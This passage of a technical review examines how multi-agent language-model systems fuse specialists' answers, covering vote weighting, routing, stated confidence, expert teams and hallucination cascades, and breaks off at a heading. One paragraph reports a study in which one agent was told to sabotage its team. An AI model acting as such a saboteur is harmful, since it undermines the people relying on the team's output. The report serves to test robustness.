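The second premise is right about slips. Semantic entropy can detect slips only because the answers change between attempts. It detected them well on all four models that Tan and colleagues tested, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Misconceptions can also differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen consistently repeated an error. This figure is not directly comparable to the 87% agreement on Colombian law, which covers only models that were wrong and had three wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% includes questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly. It also comes from open-ended answers, which can be wrong in many more ways, and counts only errors that both models repeated in all their samples.

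A second model can therefore expose errors that repeated sampling misses. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer, then added a detector that used a different model's activity as that model read the same answer. Adding the second detector improved detection of repeated errors for all four models. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

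This variation doesn't depend on expert prompts. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three different birthdays for Kalai without being assigned different roles. Such disagreement is useful even when every answer is wrong, because a system can respond by declining to answer or looking up the fact. The voting equations in the Multi-Modal Generative Fuzzy System instead return an answer however much the specialists disagree. If three specialists each invented a different birthday, the equations could use the relevance grades to select one as the panel's answer.

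## Whether relevance grades show which answer to trust

When specialists disagree, the result depends on whether relevance grades show which answers deserve more trust, which is the designers' third premise. Software can already recognise a question's field quite well. When the specialists are different models, recognising the field adds a few percentage points of accuracy over always using the best model. It should add much less when the specialists are one model given several expert prompts.

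### Relevance and reliability

Relevance is how closely a question matches a field, while reliability is the probability that a particular specialist will answer a particular question correctly. In people the two usually go together, because a historian has spent years learning history. An expert prompt gives a model the title without that training, so claiming that its relevance predicts its reliability requires evidence.

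A domain analyst would probably grade the question "On what day of the week did the Suez Canal open?" High for history and much lower for mathematics. But a specialist that knows the date, 17 November 1869, still has to work out the weekday, and the mathematics specialist may be more likely to get the correct answer, Wednesday.

Grades also don't reflect how difficult a question is. "When did the Suez Canal open?" and "How many labourers were digging the canal on 1 March 1862?" are both history questions, so both should get a High grade. A good model will almost certainly answer the first correctly, but any exact number it gives for the second is probably invented. The grade doesn't depend on the answer either, because the domain analyst assigns it beforehand. If the history specialist answers 1869 on one attempt and 1859 on the next, both answers have the same grade.

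In the Hepburn example, the history specialist named the wrong film and the arts and design specialist named the right one, yet both had a Medium grade. Yang and colleagues (2024) say the history answer had little effect because its grade was only Medium. That can't be the whole reason, since the same grade did not count against arts and design.

Yang and colleagues also report that the grades for this question matched human experts' judgement. This is some evidence that the grades measure relevance as intended, but it does not show that specialists with higher grades are more accurate.

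The closest thing to a test of the grades is a SHAP analysis. SHAP is a method from game theory that divides a model's output into contributions from each input. Yang and colleagues converted the six grades to numbers from 0.0 (Low) to 1.0 (High), with Medium at 0.6, and calculated SHAP values for 30,000 points from the trivia tasks. The SHAP values were about zero for low grades and mostly positive for high grades. In the 2025 version of the analysis, the values for High were concentrated above 0.1.

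These results link the grades to the system's output, but they don't show whether answers with higher grades are more likely to be true. If the fusing agent always copied the specialist with the High grade, the grades would have large SHAP values even if that specialist was always wrong. Part of the pattern may also come from how the analysis coded unused fields. XAgents had 20 fields available but used only three for each subtask in the published examples. If the analysis coded the unused fields as Low, they would have had no effect because no specialist answered for them.

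A direct test would compare the share of right answers at each grade, using the answers and grades stored for the shuffling experiment proposed earlier. Those shares would also provide a basis for weighting votes.

### How much a vote should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and a specialist that is right with probability p chooses the first. The first answer is now p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second. If the specialists err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Each vote should therefore have the weight

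w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may differ in ability. The rule gives a specialist zero weight if it is right half the time and negative weight if it is right less often, because its vote is then evidence for the other answer.

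With m options and evenly spread errors, a specialist gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − p)/(m − 1). The weight becomes

w = ln(p(m − 1) / (1 − p)).

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this weight is optimal for a panel of language models with independent errors. The weight rises with the number of options because agreement becomes stronger evidence. Two specialists that are both wrong on a true-or-false question must agree, but on a question with ten options they can pick different answers from the nine wrong ones.

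Suppose there are three independent specialists. The expert is right 90% of the time and has a High grade. The other two are each right 60% of the time and have Medium grades.

When a question has only two possible answers, all the specialists who are wrong give the same answer. The majority is right if the expert and at least one weaker specialist are right (0.9 × 0.84), or if the expert is wrong and both weaker specialists are right (0.1 × 0.36). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, well below the expert's own 90%.

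Now suppose that wrong answers never coincide, so a wrong answer can no longer win the vote. On 14.4% of questions, the expert is right and both others are wrong. All three answers then differ, and the expert's High grade breaks the tie correctly. Under this assumption, the vote-then-grade rule is right 93.6% of the time.

Between these extremes, the rule's accuracy is

93.6% − 14.4% × q,

where q is how often the two weaker specialists agree when both are wrong. With evenly spread errors, q = 1/(m − 1). The table shows the accuracy of the rule and the optimal weights.

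| Options | Weight of the expert | Weight of the two weaker specialists together | Accuracy of votes first, then grades | Accuracy of the expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 79.2% | 90% |
| 4 | 3.30 | 3.01 | 88.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 6 | 3.81 | 4.03 | 90.7% | 90% |
| 10 | 4.39 | 5.21 | 92.0% | 90% |

The two weaker specialists should outweigh the expert only when there are more than five options. More generally, they must give the same answer on fewer than a quarter of the questions they both get wrong, which a long list of options does not guarantee. On the mostly ten-option leaderboard that Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time. At that rate the vote-then-grade rule would be right 87.6% of the time, so asking only the expert would be better.

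Using the numbers that Yang and colleagues assigned to the grades as weights would not solve this. Two Mediums add up to 1.2 and outweigh one High at 1.0, however many options there are. In the example, the expert's vote should count 5.4 times as much as a weaker specialist's with two options but only 1.7 times as much with ten, so no fixed scale can be right in both cases.

Still, counting votes first is a sensible rule when the specialists are about equally reliable. Suppose that specialists with a Medium grade are right 80% of the time. One High specialist would outweigh two Mediums that agree only if it were right more than 94% of the time with two answer options, or more than 98% with five. Expert prompts make a much smaller difference. In the studies described earlier, answering as an expert in the right field instead of an unrelated one raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points.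 Ai and colleagues also proved that a plain majority vote is optimal when all the agents are equally accurate.

The rule uses the grades only to break ties. This is appropriate if the grades reflect only tiny differences in reliability, but the rule then breaks ties little better than chance. If the grades reflect large differences, as in the 90/60/60 example, they could be very useful, and the rule discards much of that information on questions with few plausible answers.

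### Estimating accuracy from past answers

To set better weights, a designer must first estimate how accurate each specialist is. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses what happens when the weights are based on such estimates. Small tests can make the weights unreliable. A specialist that answers all ten of its test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight, which the others could not outvote. One that gets 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.8 and 3.5 on two-option questions.

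For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich propose a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it undervalues highly accurate experts. Under this rule, six specialists that are each right 60% of the time (total weight 0.6) outvote one that is right 99.9% of the time (0.499). Under the optimal weights, the one expert would outvote the six, by 6.9 to 2.4.

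Measuring each specialist's accuracy by field takes even more data. With 20 specialists and 20 fields there are 400 combinations, so a rough estimate from 20 questions per combination would require 8,000 answers to questions with known solutions.

Ai and colleagues found a way to estimate models' accuracy without an answer key. If models err independently, those that agree with the others more often are probably more accurate, so each model's accuracy can be estimated roughly from how often they agree over many questions. They tried this with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on three tests: MMLU, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, and predictions of which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

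| Test | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| Preferences | 72.21 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| Maternal health | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

The weighted vote beat the majority vote on every test, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It also beat the best member on two of the three tests, although a designer would need an answer key to know which member was best. Weights helped most when the majority vote was likely to be wrong. On MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time and the majority vote 17.2%.

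The formula still assumes independent errors, as Turkmen and colleagues state in their derivation for language models, so it gives too much combined weight to specialists that share errors.

In these experiments, each model had one weight for the whole test. Ai and colleagues leave open how to set a different weight for each question. Relevance grades are one attempt to do this, using only the question's field.

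### Sending the question to one specialist

If one specialist has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, the system needs only that specialist's answer. Researchers call this routing. Routing provides useful evidence because researchers can compare real routers with an ideal router that always identifies the type of question correctly.

This worked well in an early study with true specialists. In *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise*, Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network, the fuser, to choose among language models using their internal representations of the question and answer. One experiment used four sentiment classifiers, fine-tuned respectively on financial tweets, poems, auditors' reports and reviews. The fuser chose the matching model 99.1% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 79.4% for the best single model.

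Here relevance was almost the same as reliability. The model for financial tweets was right on 87.5% of tweets but only 0.4% of reviews, though some of these failures may reflect different sets of labels more than poor classification. The field was also easy to recognise, since the fuser did nearly as well when it was given the representations of only one of the four models.

The gain was smaller when Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues used general models instead. They took 15 open models with about 7 billion parameters each and counted the most accurate model on each of MMLU's 57 subjects as the expert for that subject. The best single model scored 47.4% overall. Always choosing the subject's expert would have scored 51.6%, which is 4.2 points higher, and the best trained fuser scored 49.9%.

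Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *LLMRouterBench*. In one part, they ran 20 small models on 15 datasets covering mathematics, code, logic, knowledge and other tasks. The table shows average accuracy, as summarised in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026).

| Method of choosing a model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| The best single model every time | 68.0% |
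| The best router tested | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that is right, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The fourth row is close to what perfect relevance grades could achieve. It requires knowing what kind of question has arrived and which model does best on that kind, but nothing about the individual question. This adds 5.1 points to the best single model, about a fifth of the distance to the at-least-one-correct score. (With 20 models, lucky guesses inflate that score.)

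The best router was only 1.2 points below this ideal, so recognising the kind of question is no longer the main problem. Routers do poorly when few models answer correctly. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, the method with the best overall score chose one of those models 24.6% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports the same limit for 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The routers learned which models are generally strong at which kinds of question, but they could not predict which would succeed on a particular hard question. More training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning added an average of 1.24 points for eight of the routers. The study suggests that routers may need evidence from a first attempt at the question, because some difficulties don't show in its wording. A relevance grade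 has the same limitation, since the domain analyst also sees only the question.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Lee ran 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, twice on 294 questions. On 29 questions, the best single model failed and another model was right both times. A fixed table with one model for each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29 (72%), versus a fifth in the previous comparison. Requiring two right answers probably explains part of the difference, because it removes many lucky guesses.

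However, Lee used the same questions to choose the models for the table and to score it. With 14 models and only 42 questions per task type, some winners will have been lucky. Between the two identical runs, 5.37% of individual results changed. Five different models counted as the best single model, depending on how Lee scored the answers and which languages the comparison covered. The task types, such as coding, mathematics and tool use, were also broad. All the general knowledge questions formed a single type, so the study does not show whether separating history from biology would help.

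Lee's table and the ideal per-dataset choice also include a record of which model has done best on each kind of question, which XAgents' grades lack. Identifying a question as history is useful only if the system also knows which specialist is good at history, and XAgents infers this from the specialist's title.

### Asking how certain each answer is

A model's uncertainty can vary from one question to the next within a field, so it could supply the information that relevance grades leave out. Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, combined it with measured accuracy. Their system first uses a tenth of the data to rank six open models, multiplying each one's accuracy by how well its uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It keeps the top few models. For each new question, it returns the answer from the model with the highest value of

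accuracy × (1 − uncertainty).

For example, a model with an accuracy of 80% and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets 0.40, while a model with an accuracy of 50% and an uncertainty of 0.1 gets 0.45. The system chooses the less accurate model's answer because its uncertainty is lower this time. If uncertainty were the same for every answer, the system would always choose the most accurate model.

Dey and colleagues tried semantic entropy and two other measures of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and Haloscope uses the model's internal activity. The table shows percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and FACTOR, which tests facts from news articles.

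| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41.7 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| Fusion with perplexity | 56.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| Fusion with Haloscope | 60.8 | 71.5 | 81.4 |
| Fusion with semantic entropy | 51.3 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

All three versions beat the majority vote, but by very different amounts. With semantic entropy, the lead on TriviaQA was less than a point, and no measure was best on all the datasets. The majority vote also included all six models, while the fusion system kept only three to five. The fusion system's accuracy fell sharply when it kept too many, so leaving out weak models probably accounts for some of the gain.

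The formula also assumes that uncertainty means the same thing for every model, which is doubtful when specialists answer outside their fields. Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues demonstrated the problem using 20 image classifiers, each trained on a different part of a collection. Choosing the most confident classifier gave 74.1% accuracy, averaging all 20 gave 76.6%, and a fuser trained on labelled images reached 82.1%. A classifier can be confidently wrong about a kind of image it has never seen. The fuser could learn when this happens only because it was trained on 10,000 labelled images.

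The option that takes the least computation is to ask the model to state how confident it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 TriviaQA questions and models from two families. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.956 and 0.937, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between an answer and three further samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only nine and eight wrong answers. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. On 100 claims from biographies, confidence was only modestly higher for supported claims than for contradicted ones.

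Other results are worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Liu (2026), in *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support*, tested a panel of expert prompts and found that single agents averaged 0.86 in confidence and 0.50 in accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with that accuracy should have a weight of zero, but its stated confidence would give it a weight of 1.8. Liu developed the system and published the results independently, so others need to confirm them.

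Even good confidence scores may not help a fusing agent choose. A model might report 95% for every answer to an easy question and 40% for every answer to a hard one. These scores would separate right answers from wrong ones very well across a whole test. But if three such specialists give different answers to a hard question, they will all report 40%, and the fusing agent will have no reason to prefer any of them.

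Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked for this effect by drawing 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 198 hard science questions. The probabilities the model gave to its answers were of some use in predicting which questions it would get right. Within a single question, though, the model was no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Even when a sampled answer differed from the most common one, the model was typically almost certain of it.

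*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates how weighting votes by confidence could help, using a model that is right 60% of the time. A plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten would be enough if right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones. Such weights require confidence to differ between right and wrong answers to the same question, and Bahuguna found no such difference. That result comes from a small model on one set of questions, and stronger models may do better.

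### Specialists that cannot see the difference

Weights are harder to set when specialists have different information. For example, one agent might be able to search current clinical trials while another has only training data that is two years out of date. If they disagree about a new therapy, the second agent may have reasoned well from old evidence. Its general accuracy in medicine would be a poor guide to how much weight its answer should get on this question.

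*Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a way to represent this. A designer lists the possible answers and marks which ones each specialist cannot tell apart. Each specialist assigns a probability to every answer, but must give equal probabilities to those it cannot tell apart. A critic averages the specialists' beliefs to update a shared target, and each specialist moves towards the part of the target it can represent.

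One of their examples concerns a new technology with four possible assessments:

- Recent data confirm that it works.
- The evidence is uncertain.
- Older theory already pointed to problems.
- Recent data reveal harmful side effects.

A specialist with outdated knowledge can recognise the third answer but cannot tell the other three apart. If the critic's target is 65%, 15%, 10% and 10%, the specialist's version is 30%, 30%, 10% and 30%, because it spreads the combined 90% evenly over the three answers it cannot tell apart. After 30 rounds, the specialist had almost exactly matched this version but remained measurably further from the critic's full target. Kostka and Chudziak interpret that gap as a sign that the specialist needs newer information rather than more discussion.

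The idea fits the optimal weights. A specialist that cannot tell two answers apart is equally likely to be right about either, so its vote between them should have a weight of zero. In the earlier example, only the history specialist had a document with the canal's opening date. The engineering and finance specialists' votes between 1869 and 1859 would therefore have no weight, and a High grade for history would not be needed to protect the right answer.

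Kostka and Chudziak's critic, however, gives every specialist's beliefs equal weight when it updates the target, including beliefs about answers that the specialist cannot distinguish. In the technology example, the critic's initial target already reflected the up-to-date assessment. The simulation therefore tested whether the specialists would converge, not whether the critic could identify which of them to trust, and it used no real language models. Applying the method to a real panel would also require someone to determine which answers each specialist cannot distinguish. This is feasible when the limit depends on a search tool or a training cut-off date, but specialists that differ only in their expert prompts have no comparable limit to identify.

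## Whether the fusing agent keeps the right answer or blends it away

Good specialists and accurate grades are useful only if the fusing agent acts on them. The designers' fourth premise is that it will, but the evidence is mixed. Groups of models that discuss a ranking tend to compromise with their best-informed member instead of following it. A single model that merges answers step by step can do better, and training can improve it further, though the clearest gains from training are in mathematics, where the fusing model can check the reasoning behind an answer.

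### Midpoints, hedges and contradictions

Averaging a number pulls the best answer towards the others. Suppose one specialist knows that the Suez Canal is 193 km long and three others all answer 153 km. The average is 163 km, so three quarters of the others' error remains. In general, if one of n members is exactly right and the rest share an error d, an equal average has an error of

d(n − 1)/n.

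That is half of d with two members, three quarters with four and seven eighths with eight. Each extra non-expert therefore makes the result worse. (The loss is smaller if the non-experts err in different directions, because their errors partly cancel.)

Rankings work in much the same way. Researchers often score them by adding up how many places each item is from its correct position. If one member correctly ranks an item 13th and another ranks it 7th, putting it 10th adds three to the error.

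Names and dates have no useful midpoint, so a fusing agent that tries to respect both 1859 and 1869 has to blend them in words:

- "The canal opened in the 1860s" is true but less precise than the right answer.
- "The canal opened in 1859 or 1869" leaves the reader to choose.
- "The canal opened in 1859 and was rebuilt in 1869" reconciles the dates by inventing an event.

Only the last of these adds a hallucination, but all three lose the correct answer that one specialist gave. Multiple-choice tests cannot detect this blending because the system has to pick one option.

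### Teams that know who their expert is

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether groups of models make use of their best member. Each team had four agents and followed the same procedure:

1. Each agent answers alone.
2. The agents share their answers, in random order.
3. They discuss the question for four rounds, and every agent can speak in each round.
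4. Each agent gives a final answer, and a majority vote decides.

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon ranks 15 pieces of equipment by importance. Lost at Sea is a similar task set after a yacht fire, and in Student Body President the team ranks four election candidates. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or a mixture of the two. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent the official reasoning behind the correct ranking or, in the election task, all the hidden information about the candidates.

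This set-up separates two kinds of failure. The identification gap is how much a team improves when the researchers reveal which agent is the expert. The leveraging gap is how far the informed team still falls short of the expert working alone. The table gives average ranking error, so lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
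| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling teams which member was the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, so the main problem there was using the expert's knowledge rather than identifying the expert. On the election task, it reduced error by about 1.5 points, but about two points remained. Performance dropped when an expert had to work with non-experts, but teams of four experts did roughly as well as one expert, which suggests that discussion itself does little damage.

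The prompt told the informed teams to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. Pappu and colleagues then used software to search for a better prompt for the Moon task. The resulting prompt told agents to copy the expert exactly, which reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6. XAgents may have the same problem, because its fusing agent also receives its rule as a prompt.

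The researchers also divided the expert information among all four agents, as in a panel where each specialist has their own documents. When the agents knew who held which information, the election team's error was close to that of a fully informed agent (3.8 against 2.6, a gap within the margin of error). On the Moon task, the team's error was still almost twice that of the fully informed agent.

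### The same teams on benchmark questions

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different, mostly stronger models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is the closest to a test of hallucination. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told the expert | Best individual | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
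| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline is that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but on these benchmarks the percentages compare the team with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly, which no single member reached. The uninformed team was only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best individual model on four benchmarks, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions. It was clearly behind only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points.

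Telling the team who the expert was helped on four of the five benchmarks. On SimpleQA it raised accuracy from 51% to 60%, which closed 80% of the gap to the at-least-one-correct score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it closed 41% of the gap. But the "expert" in these tests was the agent that had done best on that question, which the researchers could know only from the answer key. They even wrote in the SimpleQA prompt that the expert's first answer "is known to be correct". Relevance grades don't contain that information, so 60% is closer to an upper limit on what good grades could achieve than to a forecast.

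Discussion also raised scores on two benchmarks in a way that blending would not explain. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three teammates scored 12.5% to 15%. The team scored 14% by voting without discussion and 28% after discussion, although nobody had told the weaker models to follow GPT-5. On SimpleQA, discussion raised the vote's score by seven points. One possible reason is that these questions have a single short answer, so an agent must either keep its answer or change it. A ranking of 15 items leaves much more room for compromise.

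### Compromise, team size and sabotage

To see what went wrong in the ranking tasks, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label what agents did in 30 discussions per task. In one discussion about the Moon, a non-expert wanted to move the portable heating unit, which NASA ranks 13th, up to 7th place. The expert refused, explaining that the crew was on the sunlit side and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another non-expert then proposed 8th place as a compromise.

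Teams that made more proposals of this kind fell further behind their expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the election task. The gap was smaller in teams whose non-experts deferred more often (−0.44 and −0.68) and larger in teams whose experts gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). The correlations for Lost at Sea had the same signs but were not significant. Part of this relationship is to be expected, because moving away from the best ranking usually adds error. The correlations therefore show how the teams lost accuracy, but not why the models compromised.

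Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that the shortfall grew with team size on all three tasks, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59. The averaging formula predicts this when a team has one expert and a growing number of non-experts.

Compromise can also protect a team from a bad agent. In another experiment, no agent had expert information, but one received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team. The team's results barely suffered, although the researchers ran each condition only three times. Giving each of four members about a quarter of the influence limits how much any one of them, saboteur or expert, can change the result. A vote has a similar effect because it rejects an answer that only one agent gives, whether that answer is correct or a hallucination.

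Unlike the members of these discussing teams, XAgents' specialists do not debate their answers, so they cannot give way under pressure from one another. A separate model merges the answers, as in Mixture-of-Agents, where models combine the outputs of other models. This fusing agent still has to choose between following one answer and blending several, but we cannot tell from the experiments with discussing teams how often it would blend.

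### Seven steps for merging three experts

The best evidence that a single fusing agent can use several experts well comes from an older study. Do, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT invent three experts for each question and answer as each of them. (This was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.) A further prompt then took the model through seven steps:

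1. List the facts that more than half of the answers contain.
2. List the facts on which the answers conflict.
3. Resolve the conflicts, on the principle that facts with more support are likely to be true.
4. List the remaining facts that only one answer contains.
5. Collect the facts from steps 1, 3 and 4.
6. Write a combined answer from them.
7. Choose the best of the three original answers and the combined one.

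Multi-expert Prompting gives all the experts equal weight and uses no relevance grades. Its step 4 keeps a claim that one expert supports and none opposes, a case that XAgents' rule for conflicts does not settle.

Do and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that counted as true.

| Method | Score |
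|---|---|
| One plain answer | 68.05 |
| One expert | 80.66 |
| Three plain answers, merged in seven steps | 78.38 |
| Three experts, simple merging | 82.37 |
| Three experts, merged in seven steps | 89.35 |
| Five experts, merged in seven steps | 85.92 |
| Ten experts, merged in seven steps | 84.82 |

The prompt for simple merging contained only an instruction to combine the responses and then choose the best one. The seven steps added 7.0 points over simple merging, so the fusing agent's method clearly mattered. The model chose the combined answer over the three originals on 95% of the questions, so the gain came mainly from synthesis.

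The expert prompts mattered too. With the same seven steps, three experts beat three plain answers by 11.0 points. But the plain answers were a weak form of repeated sampling, because the researchers set ChatGPT's randomness to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Varying the randomness didn't help the plain answers, as the score fell six points to 72.21, but a change of that size from one setting suggests that the scores are sensitive to details.

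The score fell by 4.5 points when the number of experts rose from three to ten, perhaps because a longer list of claims is harder to merge.

### When the majority is wrong

In one of Do and colleagues' examples, about a superstition, a "superstition expert" and a "folklore historian" both wrongly answered that it brings bad luck, while an "animal behaviorist" answered that it has no real impact. Repeated sampling and a debate between agents also gave bad luck as the final answer. Multi-expert Prompting's combined answer included the behaviorist's point, and the researchers count that combined answer as correct.

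A strict vote would have returned the wrong answer by two to one. XAgents considers votes before grades, so the grades could not have changed this. Even if grades had come first, they might not have helped, since a domain analyst would probably rate folklore above animal behaviour for relevance to a superstition.

The behaviorist's view survived because the fusing agent kept it as a separate fact. If the agent had listed it in step 2 as a conflict with the other answers, step 3 would have favoured the majority. The method therefore depends on how the model sorts the claims, and Do and colleagues found that both models they tested sometimes misinterpreted differences between answers.

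The combined answer also kept the mention of bad luck. This can be harmless, because the fusing agent turned a false claim about the world into a true claim about what people believe ("people believe it brings bad luck, but it has no real effect"). Such rewording cannot settle a question like when the canal opened.

Removing individual steps gave similar results. The score was 87.51 without the two steps that find and resolve conflicts, and 86.90 without the step that collects lone facts. Keeping lone facts therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as letting the majority settle conflicts. But both losses are small. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of such a difference is about 1.6 points if the errors are independent.

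A fine-tuned version of ChatGPT judged which answers were true. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, even if it gives little information. A cautious combined answer could therefore score well without being more informative, and a model used as a judge could rate an answer as true because of its careful tone.

Two other tests are less favourable to the method:

- **Unsupported names.** Do and colleagues had the model continue texts that began with a false statement, and measured how many names in the result lacked support in reference material. The error was 12.90% for one plain answer and 9.45% for Multi-expert Prompting. When the model wrote several plain answers and picked the most consistent, it was 9.71%, which is almost as good.
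- **Multiple-choice questions.** On ten sets of questions in science, medicine and other subjects, repeated sampling with chain-of-thought and a vote beat Multi-expert Prompting on nine with ChatGPT and on all ten with Mistral 7B. In college medicine, for example, ChatGPT scored 64.0% with repeated sampling and 54.1% with the experts.

Do and colleagues point out that the seven steps are meant for long answers with several viewpoints. Even so, the large advantage on TruthfulQA did not carry over to questions with an answer key.

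### Keeping everything

A fusing agent can also lose correct information by being too selective. Shamay (2026), in *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 pick out important items from workplace messages five times and then merge the five lists. Shamay compared the merged list with a union, which keeps every item that appears on at least one list.

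The measure was recall, the share of the truly important items that the system found. The model's merged list scored 0.073 lower than the union, because the model tended to drop correct items that appeared on only one list. With a prompt that stressed completeness, the merged list still scored 0.002 lower than the union.

No selection from the lists can have higher recall than their union, so the model could at best have tied with it. The union also keeps every false item, which recall does not penalise. If each of five independent lists includes a certain true item with probability 60% and a certain false item with probability 5%, the union includes the true item with probability of about 99% and the false item with probability of about 23%.

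| Rule | Keeps the true item | Keeps the false item |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 99% | 23% |
| At least three of the five lists | 68% | 0.1% |

A union is therefore a good choice for finding every task in an inbox, where missing an item is worse than including a spurious one. To suppress hallucination, a system needs to reject false items, and Shamay's result does not show whether the model was better at that. The study is also narrow, since all the messages came from one person's working week and Shamay alone judged which were important.

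### How one agent's error becomes everyone's

In XAgents, agents can pass on false claims as well as vote for them, because the answer to one subtask becomes part of the input for later ones. Suppose the fusing agent wrongly accepted one specialist's claim that Katharine Hepburn won her second Oscar for *The Lion in Winter*, and the next subtask asked how her character develops in the film. All the specialists would then discuss the same wrong character, and there would be no dissenting answer to vote for.

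Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed individual claims through 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. When a claim moved from one agent to the next, the outcomes were:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It remained false | 21.3% |
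| It became less serious | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled a true claim | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Later agents corrected or softened more claims than they left unchanged or made worse. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because some agents deleted or spoiled true claims as they removed false ones.

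The main experiment exaggerates how much the chain itself helped. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for the third, so the models seem to have always answered in the same order. Some of the improvement may come from ending with Llama, which had the lowest hallucination score. But when Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it scored in first position. Seeing earlier answers therefore appears to have helped, although the models answered in sequence rather than in parallel.

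### Training a model to overrule the majority

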